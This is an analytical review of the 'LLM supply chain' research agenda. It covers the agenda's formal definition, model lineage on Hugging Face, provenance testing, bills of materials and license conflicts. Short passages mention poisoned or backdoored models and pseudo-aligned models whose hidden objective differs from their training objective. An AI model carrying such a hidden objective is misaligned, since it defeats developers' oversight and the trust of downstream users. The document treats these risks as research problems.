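# The large language model supply chain as a research agenda

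## What the agenda proposes and how it defines the supply chain

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and that can then answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. No developer makes every component of a model. Developers gather text from websites, books and code repositories, rent or buy thousands of specialised processors, and write the training program with free frameworks such as PyTorch. Training produces the model's weights, a set of numbers that can fill hundreds of gigabytes. Other companies then build chatbots, programming assistants and automated agents on those weights. The *LLM supply chain* is the network of components from which people build language models and their applications, together with the dependencies between those components. Whatever went into a component is upstream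 of it, and whatever people build on it is downstream.

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so most developers make a derived model from a base model that someone else has published. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so the model needs less memory. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. Distillation trains a new, usually smaller model to imitate the outputs of an existing one.

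Publishers share models on websites called model hubs, the best known of which is Hugging Face. Each model is published with a model card, a page of description and metadata that may give the model's purpose, license, base model and training data. The card's reliability depends on the publisher's honesty. According to *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* (2025), an entry in the security foundation OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications, model cards "offer no guarantees on the origin of the model".

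The phrase "supply chain" comes from open-source software. An ordinary program depends on packages that strangers wrote, and those packages depend on others. In December 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a free logging library for Java, exposed a great many products whose makers hadn't chosen the library themselves but had included it through another package. Researchers in this area study which programs rely on which code, how flaws spread, and whose licenses apply.

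### From a prose outline to a formal network

In April 2024, Shenao Wang, Yanjie Zhao, Xinyi Hou and Haoyu Wang, of Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, proposed asking the same questions about language models. Their paper, *Large Language Model Supply Chain*, is a research agenda. It surveys open problems and suggests ways to solve them, but reports no experiments.

The paper changed considerably before publication. The April version described infrastructure, model lifecycle and applications in prose, and its chapter on applications discussed the prospect of an app store for language models, models small enough for phones, and expert models for fields such as law and medicine. By the third version, in November 2024, the paper had a formal definition, included computing resources as a component, and labelled each problem by viewpoint (software engineering, security and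 privacy, or both). Agents had replaced the phone-sized and expert models. The part on releasing and sharing models had grown from two problems to four, with license compatibility and poisoned models added.

*ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* published the paper in 2025 (volume 34, issue 5). The same issue included an agenda for ordinary software, *Research Directions in Software Supply Chain Security*, by Williams, Benedetti and Hamer. Their agenda drew partly on outreach to practitioners about their difficulties, whereas Wang and colleagues worked from the literature.

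### The definition

Wang and colleagues define the LLM supply chain as a network $S = (C, D)$, where $C$ is a set of components and $D$ a set of dependencies. There are five kinds of component, $C = \{R, T, D, M, A\}$:

- computational resources (R), such as processors, computing clusters and cloud platforms;
- tools (T), such as training frameworks, programs for cleaning data or quantizing models, and kits for building applications;
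- datasets (D);
- models (M);
- applications (A), such as chatbots and agents.

A dependency $d_{ij}$ links component $i$ to component $j$, where $i$ and $j$ may be any members of $C$. The agenda lists nine links, each with the problems that can spread through it.

| Link | From and to | What can pass along it |
|---|---|---|
| $d_{RM}$ | resources to models | a hardware or cloud flaw becomes a single point of failure |
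| $d_{TT}$ | tools to tools | incompatible versions open security flaws |
| $d_{TD}$ | tools to datasets | faulty processing damages data quality |
| $d_{TM}$ | tools to models | reused tools bring in vulnerabilities or unintended optimizations |
| $d_{TA}$ | tools to applications | an application is only as secure and reliable as its toolkit |
| $d_{DD}$ | datasets to datasets | quality problems spread through reuse or a common source |
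| $d_{DM}$ | datasets to models | bad data harm performance, security and fairness |
| $d_{MM}$ | models to models | transfer learning or merging spreads vulnerabilities and biases |
| $d_{MA}$ | models to applications | an application inherits the model's faults |

Bias is one of the agenda's examples of a fault that passes from one part of the supply chain to another. Suppose a text collection almost always describes engineers as men. A model trained on it learns this association ($d_{DM}$), and a recruitment assistant built on the model ranks applicants accordingly ($d_{MA}$). The assistant's developer may never have seen the text collection, and inspecting the assistant's own code would not reveal the bias.

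The notation contains two slips. The letter D stands for both datasets and the set of dependencies. Using a different letter for dependencies, such as the E that mathematicians use for the edges of a graph, would fix this. The infrastructure components are also listed as "R, T, A", which would include chatbots and leave out datasets. The A should be a D, since the paper's introduction puts datasets in the infrastructure layer.

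Other weaknesses matter more. The entries describe damage but don't define when a link exists. For example, the entry for $d_{DM}$ gives no way to decide whether a model depends on a dataset that its developers used only for testing. Faults spread between particular components, but the formula links only kinds of component, so it doesn't help someone tracing a bad dataset find the models that used it. The entry for models also conflates a model with the process of making it, because it describes stages of work from architecture design to maintenance.

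Wang and colleagues include data providers, model repositories, app markets, engineers and end users in their prose description of the system, but none of the five letters stands for them. Model hubs appear in two rows of the paper's comparison with open-source software, one for development tools and one for distribution channels. That is awkward because the paper later describes hubs as potential points of failure for everyone downstream.

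### Cases that strain the definition

Five kinds of component allow 25 ordered pairs, and the list includes nine of them. At least one of the missing sixteen is now common. Developers often train models on text generated by another model, which creates a link from a model to a dataset. The general formula permits this link as $d_{MD}$, but an auditor who followed only the listed links would trace the new model back to its dataset and miss the model that generated the text. Recording the case as a form of distillation, under $d_{MM}$, would connect those two models, but it would not show that other models trained on the same dataset also depend on the model that generated it.

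A closed model, which customers reach only through a programming interface, formally fits $d_{MA}$, but the customer relies on a service. The provider can replace the weights, alter hidden instructions or tighten a filter, and the customer sees only that the answers have changed. The definition uses the same letter for this service and for a downloaded file, which stays the same until somebody edits it. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man's guidance, *Artificial intelligence supply chain vulnerabilities*, distinguishes hosted from downloaded models and lists hosting platforms and interfaces as a separate item, which is closer to what a buyer has to manage.

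The definition fits agents least well. An agent is an application in which a model decides on actions and carries them out through outside tools, such as a mailbox or a search engine. In the agenda, "tools" means the toolchain developers build with, so $d_{TA}$ covers the kit used to write the agent but does not clearly cover the mailbox it opens at run time. Covering a document that an agent retrieves while working would require a link from datasets to applications, and covering an agent that hands work to another agent would require one from applications to applications. The definition includes neither link, even though Wang and colleagues devote several of their open problems to function calling and agents. It would be easy to fix, because the formula has room for the extra links and only the descriptions of tools and models need widening, as the Isle of Man centre's list does by naming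 plugins and connectors.

### Three layers and twenty-four challenges

The agenda divides its problems into three layers: infrastructure (resources, tools and datasets), foundation models, and downstream applications. It contains 24 numbered challenges.

| Layer | Part | Challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure (9) | Computing resources, tools, datasets | nine across the three parts |
| Foundation model (10) | Training | inner and outer alignment |
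| | Testing and evaluation | performance; truthfulness; safety and ethical compliance |
| | Release and sharing | dependency analysis; risk propagation; license compatibility; poisoned or backdoored models |
| | Deployment and maintenance | model drift; use of user feedback |
| Applications (5) | Chatbots and other apps | security vulnerabilities; app-store governance |
| | Agents | optimization; vulnerable logic; escalating autonomy |

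Nine of the challenges belong to software engineering alone, seven to security and privacy alone, and eight to both.

Each part is meant to have a vision, then the current state, then challenges, each with one or more "opportunities" for research. Release and sharing is the best example of this pattern. Its vision is a hub where every model comes with version control, a traceable ancestry and a risk assessment. Currently, model cards often misdescribe their models. One challenge is to work out which model derives from which when the model card omits this, and the matching opportunity is to infer ancestry from a model's behaviour or from samples of its weights. Another proposal is a model bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into a model.

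The pattern is incomplete elsewhere. Deployment and maintenance has neither a vision nor a current state, and the application layer has no visions. Some opportunities only restate their challenge. For example, one challenge is that model drift, the decline in a model's fit as language and circumstances change, is difficult to detect, and the corresponding opportunity is to build tools that detect it. The 24 also have no ranking or test of success, which makes it hard to say later whether anyone has solved one.

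Evan Hubinger and four co-authors introduced the training challenge's terms, outer alignment and inner alignment, in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which Wang and colleagues list in their references. Training searches for a model that scores well on some objective. Outer alignment concerns whether that objective matches what the developers want. When the trained model is itself an optimizer with its own objective, inner alignment concerns whether the model's objective matches the one used in training. Hubinger and co-authors call a model pseudo-aligned if the two objectives agree on the training data but differ elsewhere.

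The agenda's two remedies do not address outer and inner alignment equally. The first is better interpretability, so that developers notice when a model "deviates from the intended behavior". Such a deviation could come from an outer alignment failure, an inner alignment failure or incompetence. Noticing it does not show which, although examining the model's internals might. The second remedy is continual feedback from users, which can improve the training objective and so bears mainly on outer alignment. More of the same training signal may not expose a pseudo-aligned model, because the model already does well on it. Neither remedy addresses the supply-chain question of whether a derived model inherits a hidden objective from its base model.

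### Does this need a field of its own?

Wang and colleagues argue that the LLM supply chain needs its own research agenda because it differs from the open-source supply chain, is more complex than earlier machine learning, and has effects that spread beyond the individual models that responsible AI work concentrates on.

The comparison with open-source software is the most detailed of these arguments. Ordinary software consists of source code, which is distributed through package managers and maintained with bug fixes. Language models add datasets, weights and prompts. They are distributed through model hubs, and maintaining them may mean retraining. The authors list copied code, library dependencies, license conflicts and vulnerable packages as problems carried over from open-source software. The new problems they list include copied models, poisoned datasets and hostile code hidden in saved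 model files. The strongest argument for a real difference is that nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code. OWASP makes the same point, calling models "binary black boxes".

But the authors also concede that the LLM chain in many ways "encompasses" the open-source one, and later work suggests that the overlap is large. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, gathered 1,229 risk issues for ordinary software libraries and 325 for models. The gap is partly due to how the issues were collected, since libraries have public vulnerability databases and the researchers had to find the model issues in user discussions. *Understanding Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025), a later paper from the Wuhan group itself, describes the chain as a network of open-source components, libraries and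 tools, and analyses packages from PyPI and NPM, the standard registries for Python and JavaScript. Under that narrower definition, the LLM supply chain is part of the open-source one.

The argument from complexity is about degree, since hubs, model cards and fine-tuning all predate the current generation of language models. *A First Look at Model Supply Chain From the Risk Perspective* counts 1.82 million models and 0.54 million dependency relations in June 2025, but these figures cover models on Hugging Face generally, not just language models. Wang and colleagues make a better case when they are specific. Methods for finding a model's ancestry exist for older networks, but several of them don't work well on language models: the training code is often secret, the weight files are so large that analysing them takes a lot of computation, and outsiders may be unable to detect a watermark that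 the original developer embedded. These problems are a good reason to develop new methods, but it is less clear that they justify a new field.

On responsible AI, some evidence supports the claim that research focuses on the model itself. In *SoK*, a later study of vulnerabilities by the same group, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers concentrate on content safety, such as jailbreaks, and overlook flaws in the underlying software. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations*, measured the imbalance by sorting the literature by component. They found 218 works on artifacts (71.9%), 66 on applications, 11 on platforms and 8 on toolchains.

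The search behind those figures included the bare phrase "LLM security", which would return many papers on jailbreaks and poisoning. "Artifacts" also includes code and software libraries along with models and data. The count therefore shows neglect of platforms and toolchains, but it is a poor measure of how much work looks beyond the model in general. The idea of cascading faults predates the agenda. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 Stanford report that the agenda cites, warned that adapted models inherit the defects of the model beneath them.

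Together, the three arguments support combining several existing lines of research, which is useful because no single specialism covers a fault that starts in a dataset and appears in an application. They do not show that the problems are mostly new.

### Earlier work and rival maps

Wang and colleagues call their paper "the first comprehensive research agenda of the LLM supply chain", and say they are the first to define the term. This may well be right for LLMs specifically, but not for pre-trained models in general. In 2022 Wenxin Jiang and co-authors published a study of the pre-trained model supply chain, which the agenda cites. The study examined eight model hubs, compared the chain with that of traditional software and proposed directions for research. In 2023, a year before the agenda's first version, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford published *Ecosystem Graphs*, a public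 catalogue that links datasets, models and applications by their dependencies. It covers three of the agenda's five components, but the agenda does not cite it. Wang and colleagues added hardware and tools, the two viewpoints and the list of problems.

Two competing descriptions of the supply chain followed within the year. Qiang Hu and co-authors covered only security and listed twelve risks, some within components and some in the connections between them. Huang and colleagues divided the chain into artifacts (data, models, prompts and code), platforms, toolchains and applications, and included people as contributors, consumers, administrators and users. They also named the relations, such as merging for models and cloning for code. The model hub fits into their scheme as a hosting platform, and retrieved documents fit as data. Their scheme is better for questions about who did what to which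 component, but the agenda's network is simpler and easier to turn into a graph.

Outside software engineering, "supply chain" can mean something different. The LSE's *Economics, AI and tech* page describes a six-stage chain that begins with raw materials and chip manufacturing, whereas the agenda starts with finished hardware. The *AI Supply Chain* project at GCSCC, a cyber security research centre at Oxford, has used workshops with organisations adopting AI to develop a taxonomy intended to give different sectors a common language.

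Ma and colleagues more bluntly describe this whole literature as "largely conceptual and high-level analysis". They include the papers by Wang, Huang and Hu, although Hu is one of their own co-authors. The description is accurate, but a research agenda can hardly be faulted for lacking measurements. A fairer test is whether other researchers can use its definition to count things, and so far they have done so by narrowing it. Ma and colleagues built a dataset called LLMSCBench from applications, models, datasets and libraries. *HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Gao and Ji, 2025) covers only models and datasets, yet its graph has 402,654 nodes and 462,524 links. Neither includes computing resources, which were part of the agenda's definition by its third version, probably because hub pages record a model's parents far more often than the machines that trained it.

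## Model reuse and provenance

When a hub page links a model to its parent, the link is a declaration by the publisher, and publishers often leave it out. Measuring how often requires an exact definition of a parent. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, define a dependency as a triple

$$d = \langle m_b, m_d, op \rangle$$

in which $m_b$ is the base model, $m_d$ the derived model and $op$ the operation that produced one from the other: fine-tuning, merging or quantization. An adapter, a small add-on that developers train while leaving the base model's weights alone, counts as fine-tuning. The definition covers less than the agenda's $d_{MM}$, since it has no place for distillation. But it links particular models, which the agenda's formula doesn't.

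"Lineage" can mean what publishers have entered on their model cards (*declared lineage*), what developers did (*actual lineage*), or what an outsider can establish with a test (*provable lineage*). These can easily differ. Google's gemma-2b-it is a fine-tuned version of gemma-2b, but its page has no link to gemma-2b, so the relationship is actual but undeclared. The publisher of mlx-community/Qwen3-0.6B converted Qwen3-0.6B to another file format but tagged the result as fine-tuned, so the declared parent is right and the declared operation is wrong. A test might show that two models are related without showing which came first.

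### Maps of the declared links

Four research groups mapped declared lineage on Hugging Face in 2025. Ma and colleagues started from the 2,975 models listed by 3,859 applications and followed fine-tuning links in both directions. Rahman and colleagues collected the hub's metadata on models and datasets. Where metadata was missing, they searched the hub's listing pages and used a language-processing program to pick out phrases such as "fine-tuned from Llama-2". Chen and colleagues read the metadata of every public model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) did the same in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, then treated the results as family trees and studied which traits models inherit.

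| Study | Starting point | Models | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 3,859 applications | 109,211 | fine-tuning only |
| Rahman and colleagues | hub metadata, 30 June 2025 | 334,020, plus 68,634 datasets | 462,524, including dataset links |
| Chen and colleagues | whole hub, 25 June 2025 | 1,817,398 | 540,838 |
| Laufer and colleagues | whole hub, 2025 | 1.86 million | all logged parent–child links |

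The totals differ mostly because the groups counted different things. The two largest include every model on the hub, whether or not it is related to another. Only 566,022 of the models Chen and colleagues counted (31%) have a declared relative, but these account for 88% of downloads. The hub has also kept growing, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that it has more than two million models.

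Some of the disagreement is harder to explain. Chen and colleagues' snapshot is only five days older than Rahman and colleagues' HuggingGraph, yet it has 13,725 models in the Llama-3.1-8B family, where HuggingGraph has 7,544 derivatives. The largest family in the earlier snapshot, with 32,554 models under Qwen1.5-0.5B, isn't in HuggingGraph's top ten. HuggingGraph therefore seems to miss a large share of the links that publishers did declare. Its crawler seems to have had a limit on how many results it could retrieve, because several of its counts of models per dataset are exactly 300.

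The dataset links in HuggingGraph need even more caution. Its ranking of the most-used datasets includes Mistral-v0.1, TinyLlama-1.1B-v1.0 and Starling-LM-7B-alpha, which are names of well-known models. Chen and colleagues list the last of these as a model. Some of the graph's dataset-to-model links are therefore probably mislabeled links between models.

Chen and colleagues give 540,838 as both the number of dependency relations and the number of derived models. Both can't be right, because a merged model has at least two parents and so contributes at least two relations. One merged model in their data has 65 parents. The figure equals the sum of their fine-tuned, merged and quantized models, so it is best read as a count of derived models.

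All the maps show that a few base models support many others, but they differ on how few. Ma and colleagues trace 98,436 of their models, or 90.1%, to 161 base models. Their method favours this result, since they began with models that applications already used and then counted the ones with more than 100 descendants. Chen and colleagues give a fairer picture by covering the whole hub. They still find very high concentration, with the ten largest families holding about 31% of the models with any declared relative, and 80% of families having five members or fewer.

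The depth of model reuse is easier to exaggerate. Both of these studies report a 40-step chain that starts from Cohere's Command R and ends in a model called command-r-1-layer. The name suggests that somebody made the series by removing layers from one model step by step, which isn't how people normally reuse models. Chen and colleagues report an average chain length of six, whereas most of Ma and colleagues' chains stop within two generations. Merging probably accounts for much of this gap. Merged models are only 2.4% of derived models, but each one joins several lines of descent, and merging is the main operation in 48.5% of Chen and colleagues' chains.

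Datasets are much harder to trace than models. Ma and colleagues had to use a language model to find dataset names in application and model descriptions, and then checked its answers by hand. Of the 2,406 datasets they identified, 68 had a recorded link to another dataset. Hardly anyone records where a dataset came from, so the other 2,338 may not all be original.

### What undeclared links do to the maps

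Chen and colleagues compared the declared and actual lineage of 378 models, drawn at random from the most-downloaded tenth of text-generation models. Two reviewers looked up each model's origins on developers' websites and in code repositories. Publishers had declared a parent for 177 models, and 172 of these declarations were correct (97.2%). Of the 201 models with no declared parent, 79 were in fact derived from another model. Correct declarations on the hub therefore covered 172 of 251 true derivations, or 68.5%.

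Publishers rarely name the wrong parent model, but they often name none. Some forget, and others have no suitable option because the hub has no tag for a change of file format.

Omissions lower the totals and also distort the maps' structure. A derived model with no declared parent looks like an original, so the maps show too many founders, families that are too small, and chains that are too short. Longer chains are less likely to appear in full. If each link independently had a 68.5% chance of appearing, a three-step chain would appear in full only about a third of the time ($0.685^3 \approx 0.32$).

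Applying the sample's rate of hidden derivation (79 in 201) to the 1.25 million models without declared relatives would add about 490,000 derived models and nearly double Chen and colleagues' count. The true number could be well below or above that estimate, because the sample covers only popular text generators and Rahman and colleagues report that nearly 400,000 models on the hub are empty entries.

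Rahman and colleagues also report that only 50,156 models, or 2.79%, provide a "model tree", the hub's display of a model's relatives. This may be the number of models with listed descendants, because it is close to Chen and colleagues' count of 49,648 base models. It can't be the number of models that name a parent, because Rahman and colleagues' graph contains 305,636 derived models.

Even a correct declaration of a model's parent can stop being useful if the parent is later deleted or changed. Over 17 weekly snapshots, Chen and colleagues saw publishers delete an average of 6,190 models a week, including 127 base models. Deleting those base models left 528 downstream models untraceable each week. Publishers also change models in place, so a link to a parent's page may not identify the weights that the developer started from. After release, 8% of models had a substantial update, while only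 0.1% used the hub's field for pointing to a newer version.

Other documentation is also thin. Laufer and colleagues found a model card for 67% of models. Models with declared relatives almost always have one, but a derived model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derived models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Chen and colleagues found a named dataset for only 11 of the 41 models tagged as fine-tuned in their sample.

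Training data is becoming harder to identify even for the models people use most. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) found that models with disclosed training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. It also describes a growing layer of intermediaries who quantize or repackage other developers' models. One intermediary, lmstudio-community, received 16.4% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, more than any original developer. Many users therefore get a model from someone who didn't train it and may not know what went into it.

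### Testing a suspected parent

If the model card doesn't name the parent model, an investigator has to identify it from other evidence. Wang and colleagues point out that secret training code, very large weight files and watermarks that outsiders may not detect all make the older methods difficult to use. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) adds that watermarking can degrade the original model and that ordinary customisation can weaken the watermark.

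These objections aren't equally strong. Outsiders can't read secret code. Large files can be read but take a lot of computation to analyse, and the agenda suggests analysing samples of them. A closed model is harder to investigate because the investigator doesn't have the file and can only send prompts and read the replies. Nikolić and colleagues' test needs only this kind of access, called black-box access.

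The test relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a derived model still answers much as its parent does. It works as follows:

1. The tester draws a set of short prompts at random and avoids any with an obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost every model continues with "be".
2. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect, the supposed parent and several control models. The controls do similar work to the supposed parent but are not ancestors of the suspect.
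3. For the supposed parent and each control, the tester calculates how often its first token (a word or piece of a word) matches the suspect's. For a parent $f$ and a suspect $g$ that agree on $k$ of $T$ prompts, this share is $\mu = k/T$.
4. A z-test, a standard test for comparing two proportions, gives the probability $p$ of seeing so large a lead over a control by chance.
5. The tester reports a derivation only if the supposed parent beats every control. The Holm–Bonferroni method sets a stricter threshold for the smallest $p$ and looser ones for the rest, to allow for the number of comparisons.

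In this example with invented numbers, a start-up says it trained its model from scratch, but a tester suspects that the model comes from model F. The tester uses 1,000 prompts and three controls. Model F matches the start-up's model on 520 of the prompts.

| Control | Matches with suspect | $z$ | $p$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 380 | 6.29 | below 0.0001 | 0.0167 |
| B | 410 | 4.93 | below 0.0001 | 0.025 |
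| C | 470 | 2.24 | 0.013 | 0.05 |

Every $p$ is below its threshold, so the tester reports a derivation. If control C had matched on 490 prompts, its $p$ would have been 0.09 and the tester would not have reported one. With 3,000 prompts and the same proportions, $p$ would fall to 0.01 and the tester would again report a derivation. More prompts let the test detect smaller differences in similarity, including ones unrelated to descent.

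The same trade-off appears in Nikolić and colleagues' results. They used two collections of popular Hugging Face models, one of models with 1 to 4 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and one of models with fewer than 1 billion. Precision is the share of reported derivations that were real, and recall is the share of real derivations that the test found.

| Prompts | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
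|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

When the tester had to pick the parent model from a list of candidates, 3,000 prompts gave 90–95% precision and 80–90% recall. When the tester named one suspected parent in advance, precision came close to 100%. Choosing prompts on which the known models disagree most cut the number needed from 3,000 to about 500.

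These are good results for a test that needs so little access, but they depend heavily on the controls. With four controls chosen at random, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the more varied set of smaller ones. If a coding model's only controls are general chatbots, any other coding model may look like its parent.

Precision also depends on how many of the tested models are derived. In the collection of smaller models, 383 of 531 were. If most of the models had independent origins, a larger share of the test's positive results would be false. The similarity measure is also symmetric in $f$ and $g$, so a high score can't show which model came first. Nor can it rule out that both descend from a third model missing from the candidates. Answering these questions requires release dates and other records.

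Nikolić and colleagues do not consider developers who disguise a model's origin. This is a serious gap for license enforcement, one of their main motivations, since a company that lies about its model's parent has a reason to alter the outputs too. The test is more convincing for an organisation that wants to find out which of its own models came from a faulty base, because nobody there is trying to fool the tester.

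### Distillation has two kinds of parent

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, along with six smaller models that it described as distilled from R1. To make them, it fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. Each small model got its starting weights from a Qwen or Llama model and much of its new behaviour from R1.

DeepSeek disclosed all this, but Chen and colleagues' triple can record only that a small model is a fine-tuned Qwen. It omits R1's role because distillation isn't among the operations. Someone who found a fault in R1's reasoning and followed the mapped links would miss these six models.

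The black-box test has a similar limitation because, when it searches a list of candidate parents, it returns only the one most similar to the suspect model. For one of DeepSeek's small Qwen models, this would probably be the Qwen model it started from, since the prompts are random fragments of text rather than the reasoning problems on which R1's influence should be strongest. If R1 were the only candidate parent and Qwen a control, R1 would have to match more often than Qwen did, and the test would probably conclude that the model was not derived from R1. For a merged model, the search would also identify only one parent.

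Secret distillation is even harder to detect. A developer who trains a new model from scratch on another model's answers copies no weights, so comparing files doesn't help. Similar answers are weak evidence because, as Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge, models trained on similar data can resemble each other without either deriving from the other. The company whose model was distilled may have better evidence in its records of who sent which prompts, but outsiders can't normally see those records.

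### Bills of materials and legal duties

Wang and colleagues' main proposal for better records is the model bill of materials. It is based on the software bill of materials, which lists the packages in a program so that users can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Wang and colleagues want a standard way to produce and maintain these lists for models, but they don't say which fields to include.

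Existing formats provide many of the fields. SPDX 3.0, a Linux Foundation standard released in 2024, has separate profiles for AI models and datasets, and can link a model to the data its developers used for training or testing. CycloneDX, an OWASP format, added support for machine-learning models in 2023. It can hold a model card, and its "pedigree" field can list a component's ancestors. The publisher fills in these fields or runs a tool that copies them from existing metadata, such as the model's hub page, in which case any gaps in the metadata carry over to the bill of materials.

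Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training content and to give companies that build on the models information about their capabilities, limits, architecture and license, and about the type and origin of their training data. The European Commission's template for the summary covers synthetic data and the models that generated it, which would reveal some distillation. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

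These duties fall mainly on developers at the top of the supply chain. Many free and open-source models are exempt from the duty to inform downstream builders, though not from the public summary. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few people who fine-tune or quantize a model come near that threshold. The law will therefore improve records for large base models but do little for the hundreds of thousands of derived models where the links are missing.

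One objection to bills of materials is that they only repeat what publishers choose to declare. Digital signatures partly address this. *Position*, a 2025 paper on supply-chain risks in open models, explores the use of Sigstore, a signing system from open-source software. A signature shows who made a declaration and whether anyone has changed the file since, so users can trace a false declaration to its author, though the signature doesn't show whether the declaration is true.

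A declared parent is also easier to check than an undeclared one, because it requires testing a single candidate instead of searching for one. Nikolić and colleagues' method was most precise in this kind of test. Such tests help catch false declarations, but Chen and colleagues found only five of those in 177. More often, the parent field is empty, and neither a signature nor a test of the declared parent can fix that.

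Filling in the field automatically would help more. Fine-tuning and quantization programs load the base model, so they already have its name or a path to its file. Many also generate a model card. They could write the parent, its exact version and the operation into the bill of materials, and the hub could ask publishers who remove these entries to explain why. A publisher determined to hide a model's parent could still do so, but most of the missing parents in Chen and colleagues' sample were probably not hidden deliberately.

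## Licenses along the chain

Someone who knows which datasets and base model went into a model still has to find out what their owners allow. A license is a copyright holder's permission to copy, change or distribute a work, usually with conditions. Code, data and models each have their own kinds of license, and one application may combine all three.

| Kind | Examples | What a reuser has to do |
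|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache-2.0, BSD | keep the copyright notice and license text; Apache-2.0 also requires a note of changed files |
| Copyleft | GPL, AGPL | release the source code of any derived program they distribute, under the same license |
| Share-alike | CC BY-SA | credit the creator and put any adaptation they share under the same license |
| Non-commercial, no-derivatives | CC BY-NC, CC BY-ND | avoid commercial use, or avoid sharing altered versions |
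| Model-specific | Llama, Gemma, OpenRAIL | obey a list of banned uses and pass it on to later users; recent Llama licenses also require a "Built with Llama" notice |
| Public domain | CC0, Unlicense | nothing |
| No license | – | get permission, because the copyright holder keeps all rights |

The last row catches people out, since a dataset that anyone can download looks free to use.

The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a search program can compare their meanings. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, found 1,656 applications on GitHub that use it. The model's license label is Apache-2.0, so a developer would probably assume it is free to reuse. But its model card lists 21 training datasets, of which nine have no declared license and three have share-alike terms. Jewitt and colleagues call this *license laundering*, the loss or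 replacement of rights and obligations as a component moves downstream.

Wang and colleagues' agenda has one licensing challenge for datasets and another for models. For datasets, the terms of text collected from the web are often unclear, and its ownership can be hard to establish. For models, copyleft terms may clash with permissive ones, some licenses restrict commercial use, and frequent updates mean developers have to keep checking. The agenda proposes automating much of this work, with tools that summarise license terms, audits that find conflicts, compliance checks built into model development, and a benchmark for testing the tools. However, it doesn't define a conflict, and neither challenge quite covers MiniLM, where the problem lies between the datasets and the model.

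### How a tool finds a conflict

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a definition precise enough for software in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*. (Bo Wang of Beijing Jiaotong University led this work, which is separate from the agenda.) They describe each license by up to 23 terms, such as commercial use or distribution, and give each term the value *can*, *cannot* or *must*. They assume that the user cannot exercise a right the license doesn't mention and can ignore an obligation it doesn't mention. They then compare each component's license with the one directly upstream.

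| Upstream value | Downstream values that pass |
|---|---|
| can | can, cannot, must |
| cannot | cannot |
| must | must |

A downstream license may therefore be stricter than the upstream one but not looser. If a dataset's license forbids commercial use and the model's license allows it, the tool reports a conflict.

Under these rules, at least 12 of MiniLM's 21 dataset links would fail. Nine of the datasets have no license, so they count as "cannot" for rights that Apache-2.0 grants. Another three have share-alike licenses, which include a "must" that Apache-2.0 lacks.

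To read the licenses automatically, the group built LiAgent, which uses two language-model agents. One extracts the terms and their values, along with the sentences that support them. If it gives the same term contradictory values, the other rereads the license and corrects the result, for up to three rounds. The researchers tested LiAgent on 124 ordinary software licenses and 16 AI-specific ones. They scored it with F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in one number. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, LiAgent had 91% precision and 83% recall on the software licenses:

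$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.91 \times 0.83}{0.91 + 0.83} \approx 0.87$$

LiDetector, an earlier tool, scored 76% on the same licenses. On the AI-specific ones, LiAgent scored 87% and LiDetector 81%. LiAgent did about as well on licenses in which the researchers had changed the value of one term, so it wasn't just reciting summaries of well-known licenses.

The 87% score measures how accurately LiAgent reads licenses. It doesn't test the comparison rules, which affect whether the conflicts LiAgent reports are real.

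### What the conflict counts include

Bo Wang and colleagues applied the rules to 68,778 supply chains, each running from a GitHub repository to a model and often on to a dataset. They found at least one conflict in 35,726 of them, or 52%.

Most of the conflicts between applications and models don't involve a restrictive license. In 23.5% of them, the application has no license and the model has Apache-2.0. In another 15.1%, the application has MIT and the model has Apache-2.0, and in 7.9% it is the other way round. Adding up the ten most common pairs, about 85% of all application-to-model conflicts involve either a missing license or an MIT–Apache pairing. (The figure is 75% without a pair that the researchers' table lists twice.)

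The group counts MIT and Apache-2.0 as incompatible because they differ on patents and attribution. Many lawyers would dispute this. The MIT license lets people sublicense the work, and Apache-2.0 lets them add different terms to their own changes, so a project that keeps both sets of notices can comply with both licenses. Some of the other conflicts are even less convincing. The rules flag GPL-3.0 applications that use Apache-2.0 models, although the Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, considers Apache-2.0 compatible with GPL-3.0. The rules also flag Apache-2.0 models trained on CC0 datasets, whose creators have waived their copyright.

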